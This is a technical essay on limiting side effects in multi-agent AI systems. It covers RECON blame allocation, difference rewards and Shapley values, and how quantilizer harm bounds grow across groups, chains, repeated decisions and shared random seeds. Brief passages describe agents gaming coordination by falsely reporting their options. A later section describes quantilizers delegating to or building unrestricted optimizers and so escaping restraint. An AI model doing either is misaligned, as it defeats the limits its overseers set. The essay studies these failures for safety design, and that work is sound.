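Coordination led to the fewest side effects for every team size, and the robots always gave up less with it than with the equal split. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that coordination doesn't use much slack. That fits the result for six robots, which gave up 2.57% on average, but hardly fits the result for seven, which gave up 35.91%. The robots could give up that much because the experiment allowed them to give up everything. The increase can't be attributed to the seventh robot alone, because the seven-robot problem also had larger areas.

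An equal split can lead to very uneven losses, which the averages don't show. With four robots, one gave up 21.64% of its task value under the equal split, while two others gave up less than 1%. Under coordination, the largest loss was 7.08%. Robots with equal shares of the penalty may have to give up different amounts of task value to avoid it, and without communication they cannot leave the job to whichever robot would lose the least.

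In the painting problem with five robots, coordination did better than the equal split only when the permitted slack was above 40%, although the robots used less than 5%. The strict slack rule, which the researchers also describe as conservative, probably explains much of this gap.

### Dividing the penalty by blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of coordination is intractable for large problems. Their algorithm, RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), lets the robots plan separately, but requires a central program that knows the joint penalty function and sees all their policies. It has four steps:

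1. Each agent calculates the best policy for its own task.
2. A monitor calculates the penalty for the resulting joint policy.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the program divides it among the agents according to blame.
4. Each agent plans again, with its task first and its share of the penalty second.

An agent's blame depends on how much it could have reduced the penalty by itself. RECON considers only alternatives that change something the agent controls and that matters for the side effect. In the corridor, it asks what the penalty would be if a robot carried a smaller shelf, not if the robot stood elsewhere in the building. Let $R_N(s)$ be the current penalty, $R_N^*$ the largest possible penalty, and $s'$ any of agent $i$'s alternatives. Then

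$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big), \qquad B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s)$$

The blame $B_i$ is the agent's share of the penalty. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. The shares add up to the joint penalty, so RECON counts each harm in the joint penalty exactly once.

Suppose the current penalty is 10, which is also the maximum. Robot A could cut it to 2, and robot B has no alternative that would change it. Ignoring ε,

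$$b_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 8) = 9, \qquad b_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0) = 5$$

so A's blame is 9/14 × 10, or about 6.4, and B's is about 3.6. Robot B pays more than a third of the penalty although it can do nothing about it.

The reason is the term $R_N^*$, which every agent gets regardless of what it could have done. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include it so that blame can't become negative when all of an agent's alternatives would make things worse. But it also makes the shares more equal, so an agent that could remove the worst possible harm alone gets at most twice the blame of one whose best alternative changes nothing. If the maximum penalty were 100 and everything else stayed the same, the blame would be about 5.2 for A and 4.8 for B.

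Bystanders reduce A's share further. With 24 robots like B, A's blame drops to 9/129 × 10, or about 0.7. If the robots subtracted blame from their task reward, A would have little reason to change its behaviour, although it could prevent four fifths of the harm. This is less serious because the objectives are ranked. An agent doesn't weigh the penalty against its task, so among the actions within its slack, it prefers even a small reduction in its penalty. RECON also still ranks A as the most blameworthy, which matters if only some of the robots plan again.

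### Difference rewards and Shapley values

The most common alternative to RECON's formula is the difference reward, which compares the group's result with the result if one agent were removed and the others stayed the same. When applied to a penalty, the difference reward is the same as the actual comparison.

The Shapley value instead averages the harm an agent adds over all possible orders of the agents, as in the corridor example. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* uses it to divide a group's blame among individuals. The table compares the three methods for a harm of 10, which is also the maximum. There is no harm if both robots are absent. Each cell gives robot A's charge and then robot B's.

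| Situation | Difference reward | Shapley value | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could cut the harm to 2, B cannot cut it | 8, 0 | 9, 1 | 6.4, 3.6 |
| The harm needs both | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both block a fire door, and either alone would | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only A blocks the door, but B could too | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 6.7, 3.3 |

For overdetermined harm (third row), the difference reward penalizes no agent, and the other two methods split the penalty equally. RECON also splits the penalty for the blocked corridor equally, as the Shapley value did.

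A charge helps only if it changes what the robots do, and the last two rows show that it can. Suppose each robot has left a shelf in front of the fire door, and B moves its shelf away. The door is still blocked, so the joint penalty stays at 10. But B's charge falls from 5 to 0 under the Shapley value and from 5 to about 3.3 under RECON, so B gains by moving its shelf first. A's charge rises, which gives A a stronger reason to move its shelf too. Under the difference reward, B's charge is 0 whether or not it moves its shelf, so it has no reason to go first.

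By this measure the Shapley value gives the better incentives, and it doesn't penalize B for a shelf that B never left there. But calculating it exactly requires the harm for every subset of the agents, and 25 agents have more than 33 million subsets. RECON needs only each agent's own alternatives. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule out the Shapley value because of the computation, and also because its usual form does not restrict the comparison to features that affect the harm. Averaging over a random sample of orders would reduce the computation but introduce some error.

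*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar trade for teams of language models. It gives each agent credit for the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent, and presents this as a lightweight alternative to Shapley-style methods. An agent whose removal changes nothing gets no positive credit. Designers often want this for a reward, because it stops an agent from profiting by repeating another's work. But when the method divides a penalty, agents who cause a harm together all escape the penalty if the harm would still have happened with any one of them removed.

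*COSAC* (2026) credits each agent in a sequence for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents that act after it. A penalty built the same way might catch some of the delayed effects that the stepwise baseline misses, such as when one agent leaves a door open and another walks through it. But this is a guess, because *COSAC* divides task rewards, not side-effect penalties.

### What happens after the robots plan again

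RECON calculates blame for the robots' initial policies. Once the robots change their policies, new side effects may appear. For example, two robots that are both blamed for using one corridor may each independently switch to the next one and block that instead. Repeating the four steps would take a lot of computation, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that another round does not always improve the joint policy.

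They instead propose using supervised learning on the original blame values to predict the penalty in situations that have not yet occurred. A second version also trains on the alternatives RECON used to calculate blame. In simulation, both generalized versions led to fewer side effects than the other methods, and the second did better than the first in a few cases.

Blame depends on what all the robots are doing, but in the warehouse simulation a robot's state records only its position, its shelf, whether it is in a corridor and its progress on its task. The robot therefore learns one penalty for carrying a large shelf through a corridor, whether or not other robots are there. This prevents some blockages, but it may also keep the robot out of an empty corridor.

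### Tests with 25 agents, 100 agents and two real robots

The simulations used three small worlds: underwater robots collecting samples near coral, cooks working near garbage bins, and warehouse robots moving shelves. In each world, 25 agents planned for their own tasks, and then some of them replanned, starting with those most to blame. The benefit mostly levelled off once half had replanned. Having all of them replan reduced the penalty by over 60% more. Some side effects remained even then, because the agents put their tasks first.

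The simulated penalty fits poorly with the paper's assumption that agents acting alone cause no harm or almost none. The penalty is $\beta \log(\alpha N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of agents doing the harmful thing. The researchers chose a logarithm because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference. But it also means that the first robot always adds more harm than the second. With α and β both 1, one robot alone causes a harm of 0.69 and a second adds only 0.41.

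It also makes the test easier in one respect. Each further agent adds less harm than the one before, so the idle comparison doesn't miss any harm, as with the ten vases. Eleven robots together cause a harm of about 2.5, but their charges under the idle comparison would add up to about 7.6, so penalizing each agent separately would have made the total penalty too high rather than zero. The simulations don't include a harm that the idle comparison misses, such as the blocked corridor.

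The difference reward used as a comparison was also modified, and it removed no side effects in the cooking and warehouse worlds. Rustagi and Saisubramanian changed it to compare the current penalty with that of the agent's *worst* alternative, where RECON uses the best. Suppose a robot's penalty is 10 when it carries a large shelf, and would be 9 with a small shelf and 2 with no shelf. Under RECON, the possible reduction is 10 − 2 = 8, but under the modified difference reward the robot is penalized only 10 − 9 = 1. An earlier version of the paper describes the change as a way to assign blame aggressively. It would do that if penalties were negative, but they are positive in the printed formulas. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary difference rewards.

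The researchers also ran a test with two real robots, which delivered boxes of different sizes in an indoor space. They measured the share of side-effect states:

| Method | Side-effect states |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 40.33% |
| Modified difference reward | 38.86% |
| Considerate reward, adapted | 46.83% |
| RECON, generalized with counterfactual data | 10.33% |

Their general explanation for why the generalized versions do better is that, as noted above, the original blame values contain no information about what happens once the robots change their routes.

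The adapted considerate reward, based on the method by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, did worse than no treatment. The printed formula may explain this, if the program used the same signs. It adds the other agents' blame to an agent's own reward, so with positive penalties and a positive weight, an agent scores higher when the others carry more blame. The original method also assumes that the others act after the agent, not at the same time.

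According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page, the penalty in this test applied when either or both robots carried a box over a marked spot. One robot could therefore cause a side effect alone, and an ordinary penalty for each robot could in principle have prevented those side effects. The drop to 10.33% is good evidence that the method works on real robots, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm that only a group can cause.

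The run times are more encouraging, since they grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, from 10 to 100, even though the number of joint states grows exponentially. RECON took longer than the modified difference reward because it compares more alternatives, and the generalized versions took longest. All the computation happens before the robots start work, so a longer run time may be acceptable.

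### Where the assumptions stop holding

Both methods need a model of the joint penalty. Relative reachability and AUP were meant to avoid damage that nobody had thought to list, but a joint penalty learned from human feedback covers only damage that somebody has already recognized, at least in similar cases. RECON can divide any penalty function, however, so a designer could try using relative reachability for the whole group as the joint penalty. For the ten robots that each break a vase, RECON would give each a penalty of about 0.1, instead of 0.001 under the actual comparison, and the penalties would add up to the whole loss. Neither paper tests this combination, and calculating reachability for a group would be much harder than for one agent.

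The agents also have to cooperate. In the coordinated algorithm, each agent tells its neighbours which actions its task allows. If one of the three robots falsely reports that it can only enter the corridor, the other two have to wait, and the dishonest robot loses nothing. RECON assigns less blame to an agent with fewer alternatives, so a company could lower its robots' penalties by building them to be less flexible. This hardly matters in a fleet with a single owner, but robots from competing companies may well meet in the same building.

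*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) considers how large a penalty must be to remove the incentive for harmful behaviour. It scales each agent's penalty by a responsibility score and concludes that inexpensive local penalties can keep emergent harm low. Its formula for the smallest sufficient penalty doesn't follow from the bound it cites. Rearranging that bound gives a smaller penalty whenever the target is below 1, so the formula errs on the side of caution. The paper also likens its penalty to potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policies, but its own penalty is meant to change them. A larger penalty can't help when the responsibility score is zero. If the score came from an ordinary difference reward, a harm that would occur even without any single agent's contribution would go unpenalized, however large the penalty.

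The tasks must not affect one another, which is hard to reconcile with the corridor example, because robots that block the corridor for people would probably get in each other's way too. Rustagi and Saisubramanian leave closely connected tasks to future work. Choudhury and colleagues also assume that a side effect appears immediately after the joint action, which excludes slow damage and harm that results from someone else's later decision.

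Finally, the harm must be tolerable. Choudhury and colleagues assume that side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic, and *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* says that putting the task first is unsuitable where safety is critical. If leaving their shelves anywhere but in front of the fire door would delay two robots by more than their slack allows, both methods let them block the door. For such cases, a designer could reverse the ranking, so that the robots first keep the joint penalty below a limit and then do as much of their task as they can. They would have to agree on who gives way when the harm depends on all of them, and a robot might never finish its task.

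## How quantilizers add up in groups and chains

Unlike a joint penalty, a quantilizer's limit on harm needs no model of the harm. The limit carries over to groups when the agents choose independently, meaning that each makes its own random draw and no draw influences another. But the factor by which harm can grow rises steeply with the number of agents. Unless a source is cited, the calculations below are derived from the single-agent bound and are not published results.

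### The bound for a group

Let $D_i$ be the base distribution of agent $i$, and let $Q_i$ be the distribution from which it actually draws. The single-agent bound limits each $Q_i(a_i)$ to $D_i(a_i)/q$. If $n$ agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so

$$Q(\vec{a}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(a_i) \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i(a_i)}{q} = \frac{D(\vec{a})}{q^n}$$

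Here $D(\vec{a})$ is the product base distribution, which gives the probability of the joint action if every agent imitated its own base distribution. The probability of any outcome is at most $1/q^n$ times what it is under $D$, and the same bound holds for the expected value of any non-negative cost. If the agents have different values of $q$, the factor is the product of the $1/q_i$.

In some cases the agents reach this limit exactly. Suppose ten stock-trading programs each draw from the most profitable tenth of human traders' actions. That tenth consists of the large sell orders, and the market crashes only if all ten programs place one at the same moment. Ten people acting independently would do this with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, while the ten quantilizers do it every time.

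Each program does only what one trader in ten would do anyway. *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that a quantilizer picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, so its chance of doing something extreme is tiny. That is a fair description of one program, but in the crash, ordinary orders add up to an extreme combination.

A larger $q$ slows the growth but does not stop it. With $q = 0.5$, each agent discards only the worse half of its actions, and the factor is still 1,024 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty.

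The group reaches the limit only if every agent's part in the harmful joint action is among its top-ranked actions. If one of the ten programs ranks large sell orders in its bottom nine tenths, it never places one and the crash never happens, so the quantilizers are safer than the people they sample from. A designer who doesn't know what the harm is can't count on any agent ranking its part that low.

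### Harm that involves only a few agents

Most harm probably doesn't require every agent at once. If each robot scratches the floor a little and the scratches add up, the total cost is $c(\vec{a}) = \sum_i c_i(a_i)$. Each robot's expected cost rises by at most a factor of $1/q$, so the total does too:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c_i] \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{D_i}[c_i] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

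A thousand robots with $q = 0.1$ therefore cause at most ten times as much scratching as a thousand imitators would. This holds even if the robots' choices are linked, because expected values still add up.

Each collision, however, involves two robots, so the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on a pair, and the factor for a pair is $1/q^2$. More generally, if the cost is a sum of non-negative terms that each depend on at most $k$ agents, the expected cost rises by a factor of at most $1/q^k$. The table shows the factors for ten agents with $q = 0.1$.

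| What each part of the cost depends on | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10 |
| Two agents | 100 |
| Three agents | 1,000 |
| All ten agents | 10,000,000,000 |

The largest group in the interaction graph that Choudhury and colleagues use for their joint penalty has size $k$. A designer with such a graph can therefore calculate the factor without knowing how bad the side effects are.

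Expected harm can grow with the number of robots even when the factor is constant. Ten robots form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so the expected number of collisions among a thousand imitators may already be very high before the factor of 100 applies.

Some harms don't split neatly into terms. In the corridor with three robots, the harm occurs when two or more are inside. Suppose the corridor is the fastest route and careful human drivers choose it one time in ten. Three imitators block it with probability

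$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Three quantilizers with $q = 0.1$ all choose the fastest route and block it every time, about 36 times as often as if they had sampled from the base distribution. Although this increase is far below the general limit of 1,000 times for three agents, people still can't get through.

A larger fleet shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose any five of 20 robots are enough to cause a blockage, and human drivers choose the narrow route one time in a hundred. If that route ranks in every robot's top tenth, each robot with $q = 0.1$ chooses it one time in ten.

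The chance of a blockage is about 1 in 730,000 with imitators and about 1 in 23 with quantilizers, roughly 32,000 times as high. For 20 agents, the general limit on this increase is a factor of $10^{20}$, which greatly overstates the danger. A blockage needs only five robots, so a better limit here is $10^5$. If each robot chooses the route with probability $r$, the chance that five or more choose it, divided by $r^5$, falls as $r$ rises. Multiplying $r$ by 10 therefore multiplies the chance of a blockage by at most $10^5$.

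### When imitation is already unsafe

All these factors compare the quantilizers with a group of imitators, which may be unsafe themselves. If a person makes a disastrous choice one time in a thousand, a thousand independent imitators that each make one choice cause at least one disaster with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This risk arises without any optimization, since an imitator is a quantilizer with $q = 1$.

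Crowding causes the same problem. If 20 robots each enter the corridor with probability 0.1, at least two are inside about 61% of the time. When there are few drivers, the route is a sensible choice for one in ten of them. But software is easy to copy, so a designer may well run far more agents than there were people in the situations that produced the base distribution.

Suppose the designer can accept a 1% chance of some disaster. If imitators cause it with probability 0.1%, the designer can let the group raise that probability by up to a factor of ten. If imitators cause it with probability 2%, no value of $q$ is safe enough in the worst case, because the risk exceeds the limit even at $q = 1$. The designer would have to use fewer agents or a different base distribution.

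### Dividing a limit among agents

A designer can also start from the factor that the whole group may reach and work backwards. If the group's total factor must not exceed $B$ and the $n$ agents share it equally, each needs

$$q = B^{-1/n}$$

The table gives the result for a total factor of 10.

| Agents | q for each agent | Share of actions each agent discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 68% |
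| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2% |

With ten agents, each can discard only the worst fifth of what people do, and with a hundred, each does little more than imitate people. Safe quantilizers in a large group therefore do little better than the people they sample from, unless the designer knows that harm involves only a few agents at a time.

A single quantilizer that chooses the joint plan for all the agents can use the same limit more efficiently. It draws many joint plans from the product base distribution, ranks them by total value, keeps the top tenth and picks one of those at random. The total factor is 10 no matter how many agents carry out the plan. In the trading example, the chance of the crash rises from one in ten billion to at most one in a billion.

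To compare the value each arrangement produces, suppose the value of each agent's action is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under its base distribution, and only the sum of these values matters. The expected totals for ten agents are as follows.

| Arrangement | Expected total value | Largest factor for joint harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten imitate | 5.0 | 1 |
| One agent has q = 0.1 and nine imitate | 5.5 | 10 |
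| Each agent has q = 0.79 | 6.0 | 10 |
| One quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses the joint plan | 6.6 | 10 |
| Each agent has q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10,000,000,000 |

The joint quantilizer does best among the three arrangements with a factor of 10 because the optimality result for single actions also applies to joint plans.

The joint quantilizer is worse at limiting harm that one agent can cause alone. Its limit applies only to the whole plan, so a single robot's harm may rise by the full factor of 10. If the ten robots quantilize separately with $q = 0.79$, no robot's own harm can rise by more than a factor of about 1.26.

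A joint quantilizer also needs a central program and a single measure of value that everyone accepts. If its base distribution comes from recordings of human teams, there may be too few recordings. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was fewer than four games. Recordings of ten people working together are probably harder to get than recordings of one person playing pinball.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) deals with long tasks that need several trained agents. Its method searches for the combination of agents with the lowest level of loss that none of them exceeds, except with a small probability α. To estimate this level, it divides α among the agents. If each of ten agents exceeds its loss limit with a probability of at most 1%, the chance that any of them does is at most 10%.

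These probabilities add up instead of multiplying because the method checks whether any single agent loses too much. In the market crash, every program might stay within its own loss limit, so this kind of division would not prevent the crash.

### Limiting the average instead of the largest ratio

A group's limit is easier to manage in logarithms, because the logarithms of independent agents' probability ratios add. A limit of a factor of 10 is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so ten agents sharing it equally get about 0.33 bits each.

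*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes how to train an agent under a limit of this form. The agent maximizes its score minus a measure of how far its distribution has moved from the base distribution. As the measure's parameter α approaches infinity, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and the trained agent approximates a quantilizer. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes the average logarithm of the ratio.

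The average logarithm is a poor substitute for the largest ratio when limiting the risk of disaster. Suppose an agent raises the probability of a disaster from one in a trillion to one in a hundred and otherwise behaves like its base distribution. The largest ratio is ten billion, but the average logarithm is only about 0.32 bits because the agent does something ordinary the other 99% of the time. The agent would therefore be within its share of 0.33 bits.

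Even the version that uses the largest ratio can miss dangerous actions in practice. The training method estimates that ratio from a sample of the agent's actions, and the sample may not include a dangerous action that the agent takes only rarely.

### One agent that decides many times

An agent that makes many decisions in a row has the same problem as a group. If it quantilizes each of $T$ decisions separately, a sequence of actions can be up to $1/q^T$ times as likely as under the base distribution. With $q = 0.1$, this bound reaches a million after six decisions.

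Taylor's finding about repeated games concerns a series of decisions like this rather than groups of agents, but the calculation above suggests that the two problems are closely connected. MIRI reports that Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

One objection from forum discussions of quantilizers is that an agent that takes a 99th-percentile action a hundred times in a row has not followed a 99th-percentile policy. One person in a hundred would follow a policy that good, but someone who chose independently each time would land in the top hundredth all hundred times with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. The agent soon reaches situations that no person ever got into, and the base distribution provides no evidence about what is safe there.

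The same commenter doesn't think this makes moderate choices worthless. Curing cancer is something humans are unlikely to do, so an AI meant to do it has to leave the human distribution at some point. Moderation at each step may still have some other benefit that nobody understands well yet.

Drawing a whole policy once, as Carey does in his tests, avoids the growth because the factor of $1/q$ then applies once to the entire game instead of to every move.

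Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also let the agent select only once, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They study environments where some states show a falsely high reward. Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, lists the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random, goes there and stays. In the simple case, they assume an agent can stay in any state.

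If 100 states are above the threshold and one of them is corrupt, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in the corrupt one. If ten such agents choose separately, the chance that at least one ends up there is about 9.6%. The risk grows much more slowly with the number of agents than it does with repeated decisions. However, the agent visits every state before selecting one, so the method is unsuitable where a single visit could be disastrous.

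### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control goes further by letting the agent make decisions throughout the task. It starts from a reference policy σ, such as the way a person would act, and an unknown non-negative penalty for being in certain states. The designer knows only an upper limit on the average penalty the reference policy incurs. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result for any penalty within that limit.

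Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy π spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Finding the best guaranteed result then amounts to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and η sets how much the designer cares about the unknown penalty. The fraction is a probability ratio, but it compares the time spent in a state and not the probability of a whole sequence of actions.

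Kosoy can use this ratio by assuming that the penalty at each moment depends only on the state at that moment, and that the total penalty is the average over time. Penalties at different times therefore add up, like the scratches from different robots, and the exponent $T$ disappears. If careful drivers spend 1% of their time in a narrow corridor and the ratio is at most 10, the robot spends at most 10% of its time there, however many decisions it makes.

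The assumption excludes some harms. Suppose a worn floor gives way when a robot crosses it ten times in a row. No single crossing is harmful, so a penalty on the robot's location can't represent the damage. The designer could add a counter to the state, so that the tenth consecutive crossing is a separate state. The guarantee would then cover the damage, but the designer has to know what to count, and each counter multiplies the number of states.

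Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy can't always be deterministic, so the agent may have to choose actions at random in some states. It is still practical to compute, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* proves that the exact policy can be found in polynomial time.

Quantilal control addresses the objection about repeated decisions fairly well, as long as costs add up over time, but it doesn't solve the problem for groups. A designer could treat the whole fleet as one agent, but even six box-pushing robots have so many joint states that an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is of little use. If each robot runs quantilal control by itself, its limit covers harm that depends on its own state but not collisions or blocked corridors, which depend on several robots' states at once.

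### When one agent selects from another's output

Agents can also work in chains where, for example, one program proposes plans, a second shortlists the best, and a third chooses from the shortlist. Suppose the first agent draws from the top fraction $q_1$ of a base distribution $D$, and the second uses the first's output distribution as its base distribution and draws from the top fraction $q_2$. If both rank plans the same way, the second agent draws from the top fraction $q_1 q_2$ of $D$.

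The first program's output is the top part of $D$ with all probabilities divided by $q_1$, so a fraction $q_2$ of this output had a probability of $q_1 q_2$ under $D$.

If three stages each keep the top 10% of what the previous stage passed on, only the top thousandth of the original distribution is left. In the single-agent example, the top thousandth of human choices was disastrous, so such a chain does something disastrous every time.

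The limit can weaken even when the programs rank plans differently. The total factor is still at most $1/(q_1 q_2)$, but the chain may no longer select the best part of $D$. If the second program ranks plans in exactly the opposite order, it keeps the worst tenth of the first program's best tenth, which lies between the 90th and 91st percentiles of the first program's ranking. Any harmful plan in that band becomes 100 times as likely as before, although neither program gets an especially good result by its own standard.

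LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A simpler relative, a program that draws $n$ plans from the base distribution and keeps the best, is easy to build. The chance that at least one of the $n$ draws is disastrous is at most $n$ times the chance for a single draw, so the probability ratio between the program and the base distribution is at most $n$.

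If each of $n$ plans is the best of $m$ draws, the best of those plans is the best of $nm$ draws. Three stages that each keep the best of ten therefore select from 1,000 draws. In the example where a thousandth of the plans are disastrous, this chain causes a disaster with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. That is lower than the 100% from the three quantilizers, but still far from safe.

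A later stage adds selection only if it has more than one option to choose from. If the first program passes on a single plan that the second must carry out, the second has no effect on the ratio. If the first program passes on ten plans, the second can pick the best one.

Chains can be hard to notice because each program's input looks normal. If a company buys a planning tool and adds its own selection step, it may take the tool's usual output as the base distribution without knowing how much selection went into it. The company's factor of 10 is then correct relative to that output, but may be far too low relative to human behaviour.

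The same thing happens over time if a designer keeps updating the base distribution from the agents' past choices. With $q = 0.5$, the first round draws from the top half of human behaviour, the second from the top half of that, and the tenth from the top 1/1,024. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep the original human data and measure every later version against it.

### Counting selection in bits

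Selecting the top fraction $q$ is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, or 3.3 bits for $q = 0.1$ and about 10 bits for $q = 0.001$. In both groups and chains, the $1/q$ factors multiply, so the bits add. The ten trading programs apply 3.3 bits each and 33 bits together, enough to single out one joint action in ten billion.

A critic on an AI safety forum argues that quantilizers achieve very little. According to the critic, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to strategies it can write down in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

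- Suppose everyone has the same long list of strategies, which a program has generated from the base distribution in a random-looking order. About one entry in every $1/q$ belongs to the top fraction $q$. The optimizer only has to give the position of such an entry, which takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, and it then does as well as the quantilizer.
- Suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that each one with an $n$-bit description has a probability of at least about $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ then picks the best strategy of that length or something at least as good.

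Both directions hold only up to a constant number of extra bits. The critic adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were not satisfied with the idea. The critic concludes that if quantilizing is much the same thing, it has failed too.

The constant matters a lot for mild quantilizers. Ten extra bits make no practical difference to an optimizer that already has a thousand, but they turn $q = 0.1$ into about $q = 0.0001$. The comparison is therefore not very informative for the values of $q$ that a cautious designer would choose.

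The argument also compares how well the two agents do, not how much harm they cause. The second direction relies on a base distribution that makes strategies likely when their descriptions are short. A strategy with a short description can be very dangerous, for example "run the strongest optimizer on this computer". If the base distribution instead reflects what people usually do, such a strategy may have a very low probability despite its short description.

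The critic is right that we can't tell from $q$ alone how safe an agent is. Ten bits of selection give the same probability ratio whether the agent selects from careful human behaviour or from a list of arbitrary programs, but the results may be very different.

### Quantilizers that build other agents

An agent can also start a chain by itself if it can build another agent. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this problem for an agent that accepts any plan above some level of expected utility. Replacing itself with a maximizer would probably meet that threshold, so the agent's rule allows it.

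Opinions differ on how far quantilizers avoid this. MIRI suggests that if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it, even though the maximizer would score highly. Arbital likewise says the key idea of quantilizing is that the agent isn't just as happy to become or build a maximizer. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

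The bound on probabilities explains both views. Suppose people delegate a task to an unrestricted optimizer once in a thousand choices, and delegating ranks at the top because it works so well. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then delegates with a probability of up to 10%. If the base probability is one in a million, the limit is one in ten thousand. So MIRI's argument works if delegation is rare enough in the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* is right that the algorithm has no other protection against it.

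A group is much more likely than a single agent to delegate to an unrestricted optimizer. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A single unrestricted optimizer may be enough to undo the restraint of the other nine agents.

Arbital considers a rule under which building a second agent could count as mild if that agent is equally mild. This seems reasonable for one generation, but a chain of agents can exploit it. If each agent selects from what its predecessor would have done and keeps the top tenth, every generation satisfies the rule, but the third draws from the top thousandth.

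A stricter rule would count the new agent's selection against its builder's limit. Arbital similarly proposes that the total should include the optimizing power of unintended optimizers that arise inside an agent or its environment. Under an overall limit of 10 bits, an agent that has already used 3.3 bits could build a successor with at most 6.7. If it built two successors that act independently, they would have to share the 6.7 bits.

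## What happens to the limits when agents are not independent

The $1/q^n$ factor for a group of $n$ quantilizers assumes that the agents' random draws are independent. If the draws are linked, the group can far exceed its limit even when every agent stays within its own. Unless a source is cited, the calculations below follow from the definitions and are not published results.

### Two agents with one random seed

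Suppose two trading programs each choose one of 1,000 shares to sell, and all 1,000 are equally likely under the base distribution. If both sell the same share, its price collapses. Both programs have $q = 0.1$ and rank the shares the same way, so they draw from the same top 100.

A computer usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two copies of a program that start from the same seed get the same numbers, so here they always pick the same share.

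| How the two programs choose | Chance that both pick the same share | Compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both imitate people, independently | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Both quantilize, independently | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| Both quantilize with the same seed | 1 | 1,000 times |

Two independent quantilizers with $q = 0.1$ can make an outcome at most 100 times as likely, but the shared seed exceeds that bound by a factor of ten. Each program still behaves as it did before, picking any given share in the top 100 with a probability of 1 in 100, which is ten times the base probability, as its limit allows. An inspector who watched only one program make a million choices could not tell whether another program was using the same seed.

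Two imitators with $q = 1$ and the same seed also pick the same share every time, so the shared seed produces the match even without selection.

The programs don't need identical rankings either. Suppose their top hundreds have 90 shares in common, and each program goes through the same randomly ordered list of all 1,000 shares until it reaches one in its own top hundred. Together the two top hundreds contain 110 shares. The programs pick the same share if the first of these 110 on the list is one of the 90 in both top hundreds, which happens 90/110, or about 82%, of the time. An overlap of 19 shares is enough to raise the chance above 10% and break the hundredfold bound.

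This is an instance of correlated sampling, a technique from theoretical computer science. Two parties share random numbers, and each draws a sample from its own distribution without knowing the other's. Suppose a fraction ε of one distribution's probability would have to move to turn it into the other. The survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) gives a method that keeps the probability of the two samples differing to at most $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method can guarantee a lower probability.

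A shared seed can also cancel an impact penalty. Suppose each of the three robots enters the corridor 5% of the time. If they choose independently, two or more are inside, blocking the corridor, 0.7% of the time. Under the actual comparison, a robot that enters gets a penalty of 10 if exactly one other robot is inside, so its expected penalty is 0.95. If the robots share a seed, all three enter together 5% of the time, which makes a blockage about seven times as likely. Yet each robot's penalty is then always 0, because two other robots are inside rather than one.

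### A limit for the whole group

To limit the group's probability ratio when agents may be linked, a designer needs a base distribution over joint actions. If two people choosing shares would pick the same one 1 time in 1,000, a limit of 10 on the pair's ratio allows two programs to pick the same share at most 1 time in 100. Two programs with a shared seed cannot meet that limit, so the designer would notice the problem.

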